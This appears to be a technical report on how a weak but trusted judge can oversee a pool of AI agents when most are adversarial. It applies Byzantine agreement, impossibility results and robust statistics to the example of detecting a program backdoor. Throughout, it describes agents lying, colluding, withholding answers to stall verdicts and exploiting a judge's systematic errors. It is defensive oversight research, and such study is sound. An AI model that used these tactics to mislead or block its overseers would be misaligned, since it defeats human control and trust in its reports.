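# What a weak but trusted judge can guarantee when most AI agents in a pool are adversarial

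## The pool, the judge and the kinds of guarantee

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to check in full. Most research on it involves one supervisor and one or two AI systems. The problem is harder when the supervisor faces a pool of AI agents, more than half of which may lie, coordinate their lies or refuse to work. Computer scientists proved theorems about closely related problems decades before anyone could build such a pool. These theorems come from research on fault-tolerant networks, cryptography and interactive proofs, in which a weak party questions a strong one.

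Suppose ten AI agents have examined a program of two million lines to find out whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. Seven are adversarial, meaning they may lie, stay silent or coordinate in whatever way does most harm. Three are honest, meaning they follow the agreed procedure and answer this question truthfully. A judge has to decide whether to install the program, but has time to read only about five hundred lines of it and cannot tell which agents are honest. In this report, n is the size of the pool, t is the number of adversarial agents and h = n − t is the number of honest ones, so in this example n = 10, t = 7 and h = 3.

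If fewer than half of the n agents were adversarial, the judge could ask everyone and go with the majority. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, dismissed that case as uninteresting and studied the rest, where the number of adversarial agents, t, ranges from n/2 to n − 1 and the judge may have only one truthful agent. They compared it to a courtroom in which two lawyers know the case thoroughly. One wants the judge to get the facts right, because then his client wins, and the other wants the judge to get them wrong. The judge has little time and doesn't know which lawyer is which.

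Pools far larger than ten already exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on the order of 10,000 agents, running at once, resolved this question about fluid flow in about 88 hours, using about 2.7 million messages. A person reading one message a second, without sleep, would need a month to read them all.

### A judge who is trusted but weak

Calling the judge trusted means only that the judge follows the rules of the procedure and that nobody can bribe or threaten the judge into breaking them. A trusted judge may still have limited ability and make wrong decisions.

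A judge can be weak in several ways. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) measures two of them. The judge has much less time than the agent it questions, and it can make only a few queries to an oracle, a source of answers that it can query but not inspect. The paper's main example of an oracle is human judgement. Suppose a model drafts a long legal contract, and only an expert can say whether each passage is correct. Paying the expert to read the whole contract to grade one training example costs too much, so the judge can ask about only a few passages.

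The judge may also lack the skill to recognise a backdoor, even when reading the line that contains it. The judge makes mistakes too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that human judges may be systematically wrong on certain topics, or that there may be reliable ways to trick them. Such errors are worse than random ones because an adversary can search for them.

(Papers variously call the judge a verifier, referee, client, learner or manager. An agent that tries to convince the judge of a claim is a prover.)

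*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), a paper on groups of large language models, separates faulty agents, which follow the procedure but get things wrong, from adversarial agents, which do not follow it. The reliable agents cannot tell the two apart. The paper counts faulty agents as honest, but it is safer for the judge to count them in t. An agent that follows the procedure but misses the backdoor does not help the judge, and a guarantee that holds whatever seven agents do also holds if some of them only make mistakes.

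### Six things the judge might want

"The judge gets it right" can mean several things, and a procedure can deliver one of them without the others.

Soundness and completeness are the oldest pair of guarantees. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedure as sound if no cheating prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability, and complete if an honest prover gets a true claim accepted. If the claim is that the program is clean, a judge can be perfectly sound by rejecting every program, which is useless, or perfectly complete by installing every program.

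The "small probability" of error can be large in a single run, because repetition shrinks it. Guan and colleagues' main theorem allows a false claim to get through one time in three. If the judge runs the procedure 26 times with fresh random choices and accepts only if every run succeeds, the chance of error falls to at most (1/3)²⁶, less than one in a trillion. An honest prover is still always accepted, because in their construction it passes every run.

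Statistical guarantees can look similar to this but be much weaker. UK AISI points out that guarantees in learning theory usually give a success rate of 1 − ε and treat the failures as random. A capable model might choose when to fail. If a judge is right about 99 percent of the program's files but the seven know which 1 percent it gets wrong, they can lie about those files, and the judge's accuracy gives little protection.

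Guaranteed output means that the procedure ends with a usable result whatever the adversarial agents do. Suppose the judge installs the program only if all ten agents sign a statement that it is clean. This rule is sound even if only one agent is honest, since that agent will not sign a false statement. But any one of the seven adversarial agents can permanently block a clean program by refusing to sign. A majority vote always produces an answer, but it is not sound, because the seven adversarial agents can choose that answer.

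The same tradeoff appears in secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result from their private data. *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Katz and colleagues, 2010) describes the two traditional designs. Protocols built for an honest majority provide full security, including a guaranteed output, but are completely insecure if the majority is dishonest. Protocols built to withstand any number of cheaters cannot guarantee an output if even one party cheats. This is because output cannot always be guaranteed without an honest majority, as *Fairness versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Cohen and Lindell, 2014) explains.

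Agreement means that everyone who acts on the verdict acts on the same verdict, which matters if several offices are going to install the program. It is the central aim of work on Byzantine agreement, in which computers must settle on a common value although some of them send conflicting messages. Agreement is compatible with everyone being wrong. The classical certificate is a set of 2f + 1 signatures on one value, where f is the number of faulty parties the system must withstand, and *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) observes that wrapping a majority verdict in such a certificate records what the agents decided and nothing about their grounds. In its example the honest agents lean five to three one way, and two adversarial votes are enough to bring that to a tie. (With f = 7 the certificate would need fifteen signatures from a pool of ten, though a judge whom everyone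 trusts can simply announce the verdict.)

Another possible guarantee is that the judge can identify cheaters. If an agent reports a backdoor in line 48,211 and the judge reads that line and its surroundings and finds nothing, the judge can expel that agent. But the judge can also learn the truth without learning who lied. If an anonymous note correctly cites line 48,211, the judge knows the program has a backdoor but not which agents hid it. Nor does catching one liar show whether the program is clean. Expulsions do improve the pool, though. After five correct ones, three honest agents face two adversarial ones, and an ordinary majority vote works again.

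The last kind of guarantee is safe abstention, which means the procedure may end without a result, but not with a wrong one. Cryptographers call this abort. The ten-signature rule abstains whenever someone refuses to sign. Whether that is safe depends on what happens next. Keeping the old program for another week is usually harmless, but if the new program closes a hole that attackers are using today, seven agents can do as much damage by refusing to sign as by lying. For debates between AI systems with a human judge, UK AISI has sketched a more deliberate kind of abstention. The procedure tests whether a small fraction of wrong human answers, placed as badly as possible, could change the result, and reports uncertainty if so.

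### Assumptions that change the answer

The same ten agents can be manageable or hopeless depending on facts about the set-up that have nothing to do with their honesty.

What the judge can guarantee depends partly on whether the agents can communicate. OpenAI's agents could message each other within their group. If the judge can question agents separately, the liars may still have agreed on a story beforehand, but they cannot adjust it to each other's answers. Guan and colleagues get a similar effect with a single model by having the judge restore a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. This guarantee fails if the model has outside storage that the judge does not also restore.

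It also matters whether the judge knows which agent sent each message. Feige and colleagues distinguish addressable agents, which each have a separate channel to the judge, from anonymous agents, whose messages arrive mixed together. With anonymous agents, half of the liars can back the correct answer and then discredit it by defending it badly. The judge cannot simply discard the bad defences, because it might discard the correct answer with them.

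Without a deadline, the judge cannot tell a refusal from a slow reply. Seven of the ten agents may never answer, so the judge can count on receiving only three answers, and the first three to arrive may all come from liars.

The order of speaking can also determine which agent controls the verdict. Suppose one honest agent and one adversarial agent each send a single bit, and the judge rules "backdoor" if the bits differ and "clean" if they match. If the adversarial agent has to speak first, the honest agent can always pick the bit that makes the verdict correct, and the judge need not know which agent is honest. Feige and colleagues remark that this settles any question the honest agent can answer. If the adversarial agent speaks last, it can make the verdict wrong in the same way.

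How easily the judge can check an answer may matter most. OpenAI's agents produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics line by line. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, after which the proof could be trusted even if some of the 10,000 agents had been lying. At the other extreme, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) note in *AI safety via debate* that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The backdoor question falls in between, because an agent that answers "yes" can point the judge to a few lines to read, but one that answers "no" has nothing comparable to show.

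Finally, t may change over time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that classical fault tolerance assumes a fixed, known number of bad parties, whereas one compromised agent can infect others. It adds that language models answer unpredictably and may turn bad gradually, and concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply. That conclusion is too strong, because the Byzantine model already allows faulty parties to do anything, including turn bad gradually. The real difficulties are that honest agents' answers can differ from one run to the next and that t is unknown.

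### How hard a question the judge can settle

Complexity theory sorts questions into classes by how the work of answering them grows with the length of the question. Polynomial growth follows some fixed power of the length. Exponential growth is far faster, because each added symbol can multiply the work. This section needs only five of these classes.

| Class | What an answer takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
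| P | Polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a "yes", once someone supplies the evidence | Can three colours fill this map so that no two neighbours match? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves? |
| EXP | Exponential time | Does this program stop within N steps, where N is a number with many digits? |
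| NEXP | Exponential time to check a "yes", with evidence that may itself be exponentially long | The map question again, for a map so vast that only a short program can describe its borders |

Each class contains the ones above it. P is known to be smaller than EXP, and NP smaller than NEXP. It is still unknown whether P is smaller than NP, that is, whether finding evidence is sometimes harder than checking it. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he does not expect to live to see a proof.

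In Feige and colleagues' definition, a judge decides a problem with help if a polynomial-time procedure ends with the right answer for every instance of the problem and every strategy of the adversarial agents. If the judge tosses coins, a tiny probability of error is allowed. The definition is demanding because a procedure that only performs well on average does not meet it.

Their simplest procedure fits the backdoor example. The judge asks all ten agents for the offending lines and reads whatever they cite. The program has a backdoor if any citation holds up, and is clean if none does. The second conclusion requires h to be at least 1, since an honest agent would have cited the lines had there been any. The procedure also assumes that ten citations fit within the judge's five hundred lines, that the judge can recognise a backdoor on sight, and that the honest agent can find it. Feige and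 colleagues meet the last assumption by giving their agents unlimited computing power. Real agents have limits, and Chen and colleagues list equal ability among the things that a debate between two models needs, along with proper incentives and one truthful side.

A judge can decide harder questions with more help. Irving and colleagues describe a polynomial-time judge that can decide questions in P on its own, questions in NP by checking one agent's evidence, and questions in PSPACE by hearing two agents argue opposite sides, both playing as well as possible. Two other theorems do not require an honest agent. A single untrusted prover can convince the judge of true answers throughout PSPACE, and several provers who cannot communicate can do so throughout NEXP. But both theorems are about problems with a complete mathematical description. Guan and colleagues stress that the theorems do not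 hold in general when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgement, so we can infer little from a complexity class alone about whether a judge can decide if a contract is fair.

### When an impossibility result transfers

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, asks under what conditions oversight procedures are provably impossible. The older literature has plenty of impossibility proofs about dishonest majorities, but many of them concern groups with no judge, where honest members can rely only on each other. Such a result applies to a pool with a trusted judge if its proof still holds after the judge is added. Checking this requires reading the proof, because the theorem's statement rarely mentions the step that a judge would break. For example, some proofs need a liar who tells different members different things about the verdict, which fails once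 a trusted judge announces the verdict to everyone.

One argument does transfer to a judge who cannot read code at all. Suppose agents 1 to 3 say that the program is clean, agents 4 to 6 say that it has a backdoor, and agents 7 to 10 stay silent. The judge would see exactly this whether the program were clean and agents 1 to 3 were the honest ones, or it had a backdoor and agents 4 to 6 were the honest ones. Further questions do not help, because the liars can reply just as honest agents would in the other situation. If the judge answers "clean" with probability p, the judge is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so no procedure beats a coin toss in both. This is true even if the judge is trusted. The argument fails if the judge can read a few cited lines, because only in the second case can somebody point to a real backdoor.

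Chen and colleagues got around a more recent barrier in the same way. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no efficient interactive proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. Roughly, if the result depends on every one of many unpredictable oracle answers, the judge has to check them all. But spot checks are enough when the result holds even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. For computations of this kind, Chen and colleagues built proofs that need no honest agent.

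## Byzantine agreement: which thresholds a trusted judge removes

Most theory about groups that contain liars goes back to the Byzantine generals problem. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, they must all attack or all retreat, and some of them are traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, reduce this to one commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Computer scientists call this task broadcast. The generals stand for computers, and a faulty computer can send different readings to different neighbours.

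In the Byzantine generals problem there is no trusted judge, and the number of traitors the generals can withstand depends on whether they can sign their messages. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that without signatures, broadcast among n generals, up to t of them traitors, is possible if and only if n > 3t. Tolerating one faulty computer therefore takes four computers, although people had generally assumed that three were enough, according to a later note on Pease and colleagues. With four generals, the commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the others what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he has.

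With unforgeable signatures, broadcast among n agents is possible for any number t of adversarial agents below n. Agreement on the agents' own inputs is harder. Every agent starts with an opinion, and all honest agents must end with the same one. If the honest agents all started with the same opinion, they must keep it. This requires n > 2t even with signatures. Seven of the ten agents who examined the program are adversarial, so signed broadcast is possible for them but agreement on their inputs is not.

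### Three agents and one liar

The one-third bound reduces to the case of three agents, one of whom lies. If n is at most 3t, we can split the pool into three groups of at most t agents and have each of the three agents simulate one group. A procedure that worked for the pool would then work for the three agents.

Lamport and colleagues give the intuition. A lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports having heard "retreat", and the first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust such reasoning, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) makes the argument short and rigorous by connecting copies of the agents' programs in a hypothetical ring. *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz,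 2021) gives a version with four machines.

Suppose agent 1 has to broadcast either "clean" or "backdoor" to agents 2 and 3, and programs P1, P2 and P3 achieve this even if one agent lies. We run P2, P3 and two copies of P1, one with the input "clean" and one with the input "backdoor", and connect them in a ring in the order P1(clean), P2, P3, P1(backdoor), and back to P1(clean). Each program has two neighbours, as it would with three agents, but P1(clean) is connected to P1(backdoor) instead of P3, and P1(backdoor) is connected to P1(clean) instead of P2. Eventually P2 and P3 each output something.

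1. P2 and P3 must output the same verdict. They see exactly what they would see in a real run if agent 1 were the liar, ran both copies of P1 in private and showed one copy to each of them. The procedure guarantees that honest agents agree.
2. P2 must output "clean". P1(clean) and P2 see what they would see if agent 3 were the liar and ran P3 and P1(backdoor) in private. Agent 1 would then be an honest sender, and agent 2 has to accept an honest sender's message.
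3. P3 must output "backdoor", for the same reason with agent 2 as the liar.

These cannot all be true, so the programs cannot exist. The argument holds for any number of rounds and any amount of computing power, but it requires that liars can imitate an honest agent with a different input. Katz points out that signatures prevent this. Agent 3 cannot produce messages in which agent 1 signs "backdoor" if agent 1 has only signed "clean".

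### What changes with one judge

The ring proof fails if all three agents can also talk to a trusted judge. Each copy of P1 in the ring then needs a judge to talk to. If the ring contains two copies of the judge, P2 and P3 no longer have to agree, because a lying agent 1 cannot connect agent 2 to one judge and agent 3 to another. If the ring contains a single judge, who hears only one copy of P1, the other copy no longer behaves like an honest sender, whose messages would have reached the judge.

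With a trusted judge, a simple procedure achieves agreement despite any number of liars, so the bound no longer applies. Agent 1 sends its message to the judge, the judge repeats it to everyone, and every honest agent adopts what the judge announces. If agent 1 stays silent, the judge announces a default.

The judge's announcement still has to reach the honest agents. Liars who relay it can withhold it, even if the judge's signature prevents them from changing it. Lamport and colleagues also warn against having all the computers read the same wire, because a faulty device can send a marginal signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. A judge avoids this by reading the signal once and announcing the result.

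*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) applies the same distinction to fault-tolerant systems. One set of machines agrees on the order of requests, and another set computes the answers. The system works as long as fewer than half of the machines computing answers are faulty, whereas earlier systems, which used the same machines for both jobs, required fewer than a third to be faulty. The one-third limit applies to reaching agreement among peers, a job that a trusted judge takes over.

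### What a signature proves

Signatures let the agents agree among themselves without a judge, even when most of them lie. *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1983) gives the standard method. A simpler protocol, in which the sender signs its message and everyone forwards it, fails because a lying sender can wait until the last round and then send the message to only a few honest agents, who have no time left to pass it on (research blog Decentralized Thoughts, 2019).

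In round k of Dolev and Strong's protocol, an agent accepts a message only if it carries signatures from k different agents, beginning with the sender. The agent then adds its own signature and forwards the message. A message accepted in round t + 1 carries t + 1 signatures, so if at most t agents are faulty, at least one signer is honest and has already sent the message to everyone. All honest agents therefore end up with the same set of messages. If the set contains exactly one message, they output it. Otherwise, they conclude that the sender is faulty.

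With seven liars this takes eight rounds, which is the minimum. Dolev and Strong (1982) proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that t rounds are too few for t faulty agents, even if the only fault is failing to relay messages. For ten agents with seven liars, the formula that Lamport and colleagues give for their signed procedure allows up to 362,880 messages, whereas Dolev and Strong's procedure needs at most 180 because each agent relays at most two values to each other agent.

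Suppose all ten agents broadcast their opinions in this way. The three honest agents now hold identical lists, on which seven agents say "clean" and three say "backdoor". Nothing in the lists shows which side is right, because a signature proves only who made a statement. If fewer than half of the agents were adversarial, everyone could adopt the majority opinion, which is how Katz turns broadcast into agreement on inputs.

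### Two worlds with the same transcript

The one-half bound, by contrast, still holds with a judge who cannot check anything the agents say. It follows from the earlier argument about ten agents whose reports fitted both a clean program and a backdoored one, and that argument applies even when only half the pool is adversarial. For example, with n = 8 and t = 4, suppose agents 1 to 4 report that the program is clean and agents 5 to 8 report a backdoor. The judge would get these same reports whether the program is clean and the first four agents are honest, or the backdoor is real and the last four are honest.

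However long the judge questions the eight agents, each possible transcript is as likely in one world as in the other, so again no rule can be right more than half the time in both. A ninth agent, if honest, would give the correct answer a five-to-four majority.

This proof already includes a judge who hears everything, and it does not require liars to tell different things to different listeners, so its result applies here. Background knowledge, such as how common backdoors are, does not solve the judge's problem. If nine programs in ten are clean, a judge who always answers "clean" is right nine times in ten but installs every backdoor.

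A judge who knows that at least h agents are honest can still use vote counts to rule out any answer with fewer than h supporters. With four honest agents out of eight, a five-to-three vote settles the question, because three supporters are too few to include all the honest agents. The liars can prevent this only by producing a four-to-four tie.

An adversarial majority can make many more vote splits ambiguous. If t = 6, only two of the eight agents are honest, and every split from six–two to two–six is possible whether or not there is a backdoor. A majority vote is now worse than tossing a coin, since the six adversaries can outvote the two honest agents every time. Trusting the minority also fails. If the two honest agents report a backdoor, four adversaries can agree with them while the other two say "clean", which makes the minority wrong.

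Questions with more possible answers are harder still. Suppose the judge wants to know which of four contractors planted the backdoor, and each of four pairs of agents accuses a different one. Any pair could be the honest one, and the judge sees the same accusations in each case. The judge's probabilities of giving each of the four answers add up to at most 1, so in at least one case the judge is right at most a quarter of the time.

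Letting the judge abstain helps with soundness, but the more adversaries it is sound against, the fewer it can tolerate while still guaranteeing a verdict. Suppose the judge must never accept a false "clean" when up to *a* of the *n* agents are adversarial, and must always accept a true "clean" when up to *b* are. Then *a* + *b* must be less than *n*. Otherwise, *n* − *b* agents could vouch for the program while the other *b* denied that it was clean. If the program is clean, the *n* − *b* are honest and the judge must accept. If it has a backdoor, they are liars, there are at most *a* of them, and the judge must refuse. The judge sees the same transcript in both cases, so it cannot meet both requirements. With ten agents, a judge that is sound against seven liars can guarantee a verdict only if at most two agents refuse to cooperate. Requiring eight signatures achieves this.

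Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, found the same limit in blockchains. Some protocols withstand 99 percent adversaries while other theorems put the maximum below 50 percent, largely because they make different assumptions about clients, who read the result without running the protocol. If clients only listen, adversarial machines can show two clients different histories. The share of adversaries that the system can withstand without contradicting itself and the share it can withstand without stalling must then add up to less than 1. The 99 percent figure assumes clients who are always watching and pass messages on. A single judge who publishes what was decided also prevents adversaries from convincing clients of different histories, but the limit on a + b remains because it concerns whether the claim is true.

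### Evidence breaks the tie

The tie disappears once the judge can read cited lines and recognise a backdoor, because only the world with the backdoor contains such lines. With the citation procedure of Feige and colleagues, the judge could then find the right answer with just one honest agent among the eight, so four are more than enough.

The judge has to limit how much each agent can cite. If each of the eight agents may cite up to sixty lines, the judge reads at most 480 lines, which is within the 500 it has time for, so the liars cannot keep it from reading a real citation by submitting false ones. But the judge will miss any backdoor that takes more than sixty lines to demonstrate.

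Only a verdict of "clean" depends on having an honest agent in the pool, because a verdict of "backdoor" is based on the code and would be correct even if all eight agents were adversarial.

The judge can still use votes to decide what to check. In *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (2024), a group of computers, most of which may be faulty, must copy a file from a trusted source while querying it as little as possible. An honest computer queries the source about a bit only if both 0 and 1 have received enough votes, then blacklists the computers that voted wrongly. With high probability, the number of queries each computer makes exceeds what it would make in a fault-free group by only a factor that grows with the logarithm of the file's length.

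### Waiting for agents who may never answer

All of this assumes that the judge knows when to stop waiting. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that when there is no limit on how long messages take, no deterministic protocol for agreeing on 0 or 1 can guarantee both agreement and a decision if one computer may stop without warning. This holds even when no computer lies and every message eventually arrives.

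A state is open if both outcomes are still possible. Some starting state must be open. If none were, we could start from a state that leads to 0 and change one computer's input at a time until we reached one that leads to 1. At some step, changing a single computer's input would flip the outcome. But if that computer were silent from the beginning, the others couldn't see its input and would have to reach the same decision in both cases, which is a contradiction.

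An open state, in which either outcome is still possible, can also be kept open. If it could not, the outcome would at some point depend on the order of two steps. Swapping steps by different computers has no effect, so both steps would have to belong to the same computer. If that computer stopped responding at that moment, the others would have to decide without it. But it might only be slow, and its next step could still lead to either outcome, including one that contradicts their decision. Messages can therefore arrive in an order that postpones the decision forever. This can happen even when no computer fails, because the others must allow for the possibility that one has.

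The theorem no longer holds if the judge never stops. Its proof depends on silencing the computer that determines the outcome, but that computer may be the judge, who cannot be silenced. The judge could announce the first reply it receives, and everyone would agree on it. This wouldn't help find a backdoor, because the first reply may be a lie.

The judge still cannot tell a stopped computer from a slow one, which is the fact behind the proof. Waiting for all n replies may take forever, so the judge can count on only n − t, and once t reaches n/2, those may all be lies. With n = 8 and t = 4, suppose four agents report finding nothing and four are silent. The silent ones may be liars who will never answer, or honest agents still reading the code.

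If liars are a minority, a judge can find the true answer without setting a deadline. The judge waits until t + 1 agents have given the same answer, where t is the maximum number of liars, so at least one of those agents must be honest. With n = 9 and t = 4, the first five replies may be four lies and one truth, so a majority of those five would be wrong. But the other four honest agents will eventually reply, and five agents will then have given the true answer. Peers without a judge need a larger margin. As another post on Decentralized Thoughts explains, they typically wait for 2f + 1 replies out of 3f + 1, where f is the number of faulty parties, so that most of the replies come from honest parties.

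Putting the arguments together gives the conditions under which the judge is sure to reach a correct verdict on the program:

| | The judge can check nothing | The judge can check evidence of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents can meet a deadline | n > 2t | n > t |
| There is no deadline | n > 2t | n > 2t |

A deadline changes the threshold only if the judge can check evidence, because the judge can then treat silence at the deadline as having nothing to report. Without a deadline, a valid citation still proves that there is a backdoor, but the judge can safely answer "clean" only after t + 1 agents have reported finding nothing, and an adversarial majority can prevent that by staying silent. Fischer and colleagues mention protocols that end only with probability 1 as a way round their theorem, but if four agents report and four stay silent, tossing coins doesn't help the judge tell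 which are honest.

The deadline must also leave enough time for at least one honest agent to find the backdoor and deliver the citation. Lamport and colleagues require a known maximum time for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that roughly agree. Here only the judge's clock matters, but the judge must know how long an honest agent needs to search two million lines. If the deadline is too short, the judge will declare a backdoored program clean even though the honest agents did nothing wrong. An adversary can cause the same error by slowing the honest agents down, for instance by overloading shared computers.

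### A proposal to vote on AI outputs

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI modules side by side and acting only when enough of them agree. To tolerate f faulty modules they use 3f + 1, of which 2f + 1 must agree. They leave open whether the modules vote among themselves or a dedicated component counts the votes. This choice changes the number of modules needed. Modules that have to agree among themselves without a firm deadline do need 3f + 1. A trusted vote counter that waits for f + 1 identical answers needs only 2f + 1, which means three modules instead of four to withstand one fault. Honest modules must give identical answers for this to work, and the paper's suggestion of reducing outputs to a short list of labels or actions would help.

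The same issue arises in the paper's example of five modules, one of them faulty, where the system acts once three or four modules have approved an action. Three approvals are too few if the modules vote among themselves, because two groups of three may share only the faulty module, which can approve a different action in each group. Three are enough if a single vote counter collects the votes, because it would detect the double vote.

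The design fails against an adversarial majority. With ten modules, it tolerates three faults and requires seven modules to agree, so seven adversarial modules can certify a backdoored program as clean on their own. If the vote counter is instead set to tolerate seven faults and wait for eight identical answers, the three honest modules can never supply eight, so the seven adversarial modules can block every verdict.

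deVadoss and Artzt also describe a self-driving car in which four modules take an object on the road for a plastic bag and one takes it for a person. The car drives on. That is reasonable if at most one module is faulty, but if the four are wrong, the vote discards the only useful report. They recognise the difficulty with thresholds: if one alarm is enough to stop the car, one faulty module can stop it whenever it likes. But the car faces this dilemma only if it cannot check the alarm. If it has time to slow down and take a closer look at the object, it can afford to listen to a single module.

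The paper concedes that modules with a shared flaw could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and recommends modules of different designs. The classical theorems also assume that honest participants carry out the protocol exactly, which language models often fail to do. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) found that prompted agents can fail to agree even where theory guarantees that a working algorithm exists. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single adversarial agent was enough to make agreement collapse. A trusted judge reduces this problem because the agents only have to answer questions and an ordinary program can count the votes.

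## Finding the reliable minority with a few trusted checks

A judge with thousands of similar questions can check a few answers itself and use the results to decide which agents to believe about the rest. If it had only one question, it would have to either check the answer or take an agent's word for it.

Without such checks, the judge can only compare the agents' answers with one another. One method is to discard the highest and lowest answers and average the rest, as sports juries often do with marks. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, studied this method for equally skilled experts forecasting a yes-or-no event. They proved that it is the best method under absolute error if liars are few enough and the judge discards as many forecasts at each end as there may be liars. Their bound on the extra error grows with γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is the liars' share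 of the pool. This ratio is 0.125 when 10 percent of the experts lie and 24.5 when 49 percent do, and at 50 percent the method discards every forecast.

### A short list instead of one answer

Suppose 100 agents each estimate a program's average running time, and only 20 are honest. The honest estimates cluster around the true value but differ a little because each agent ran its own tests. The 80 liars can split into four groups of 20 and imitate the same scatter around four false values. The judge then sees five equally plausible clusters, which extends the two-worlds argument to five worlds. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that even a judge who knew the exact distribution of the reports could not tell which cluster was right.

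The liars can't add many more candidates, though. The judge can ignore any cluster with fewer than 20 members, and 80 liars can fill only four clusters of 20. In general, if a fraction α of the reports is honest, at most 1/α separate clusters can be as large as the honest one. The judge can therefore narrow the possibilities to about 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this idea, known as list-decodable learning, into efficient algorithms for a wide range of problems. An adversary chooses all but a fraction α of the data and may look at the honest data first. False data that resembles the honest data can shift the estimate only slightly, while false data that looks very different forms a separate cluster. For points scattered around an unknown average with spread σ in each direction, the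 algorithm returns on the order of 1/α candidates, one of which lies within about σ/√α of the true average, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

Charikar and colleagues also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the judge has a few data points known to be genuine. If the five clusters of running times are far apart, the judge can pick out the right one with a single test run. With m candidates, they expect on the order of log m genuine points to be enough. Each extra point cuts the chance that a given false candidate fits better than the true one, so doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of checks.

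They also show how to produce a list of candidate answers without trusted checks. Suppose k genuine points are enough to learn the answer, but the judge has none that it knows to be genuine. The judge can draw groups of k points from the untrusted data and compute a candidate from each group. All the points in a group are genuine with probability about α^k, so roughly (1/α)^k groups should include one that is entirely genuine. For α = 0.2 and k = 3, that is 125 candidates.

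A short list can't be very precise, because the liars can place false clusters so close to the honest one that they overlap. For data that follows a bell curve with spread 1 in every direction, *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) showed that any method the judge uses to draw up a list of reasonable length can have an error as large as some multiple of √log(1/α). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) showed in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that bringing the error down to any chosen ε takes a list of exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, up to a constant in the exponent. For α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10¹¹² candidates if that constant is 1.

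The list is too long for anyone to read, but the number of checks depends only on the logarithm of its length. By the formula, the judge needs about 26,000 genuine points. Using genuine points alone, the judge would need about 100 per dimension of the data, so the untrusted data helps once there are more than about 260 dimensions. However, the algorithm also needs an amount of untrusted data exponential in the length of the list, which is impractical here. Chen, Compton and colleagues describe how best to combine trusted and untrusted data as an open problem.

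### Ratings from a mostly dishonest crowd

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied the same idea to ratings. Suppose a company has many proposed bug fixes and wants to keep the better half. It asks n agents to rate them from 0 to 1. At least αn of the agents are reliable, meaning their ratings match the judge's on average and their errors are independent. The others may give any ratings, collude, and know exactly how the reliable agents behave. The judge wants the best fraction β of the items, and will accept a selection whose average quality is at most ε lower. The procedure has four steps.

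1. Each agent rates a random selection of items.
2. An algorithm estimates which items each agent would put in the top fraction β, including items that the agent has not rated.
3. The judge rates a small random sample of items.
4. The algorithm compares every agent's estimated selection with the judge's ratings, keeps the αn selections that score best, and combines them into one.

Step 2 is needed because two agents rarely rate the same items, so the judge cannot compare them directly. It works because the reliable agents would all make nearly the same selection. The algorithm looks for selections that fit the ratings while following only a few distinct patterns across the pool. It limits the number of patterns indirectly, by limiting the nuclear norm of the table of selections, which is easier to compute with. Liars can create patterns of their own, and the hardest part of the proof bounds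 how far these can distort the selections of reliable agents. The algorithm also caps the number of items in each selection. Otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the items would outweigh honest agents who gave top marks to only a tenth.

The judge's own ratings are necessary when α is below one half, because liars could copy the reliable agents' ratings but shuffle which items they apply to, giving a bad fix the ratings of a good one. The false pattern would then be exactly as coherent as the true one.

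The procedure succeeds with 99 percent probability if each agent rates 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the judge rates 1/(βε²), up to constant and logarithmic factors. Neither number grows with the size of the pool, as long as there are about as many agents as items. When α is at most β, the judge's number of ratings is close to the minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues note that every method then needs on the order of 1/(βε²) ratings from the judge, because the task is at least as hard as telling slightly biased coins apart.

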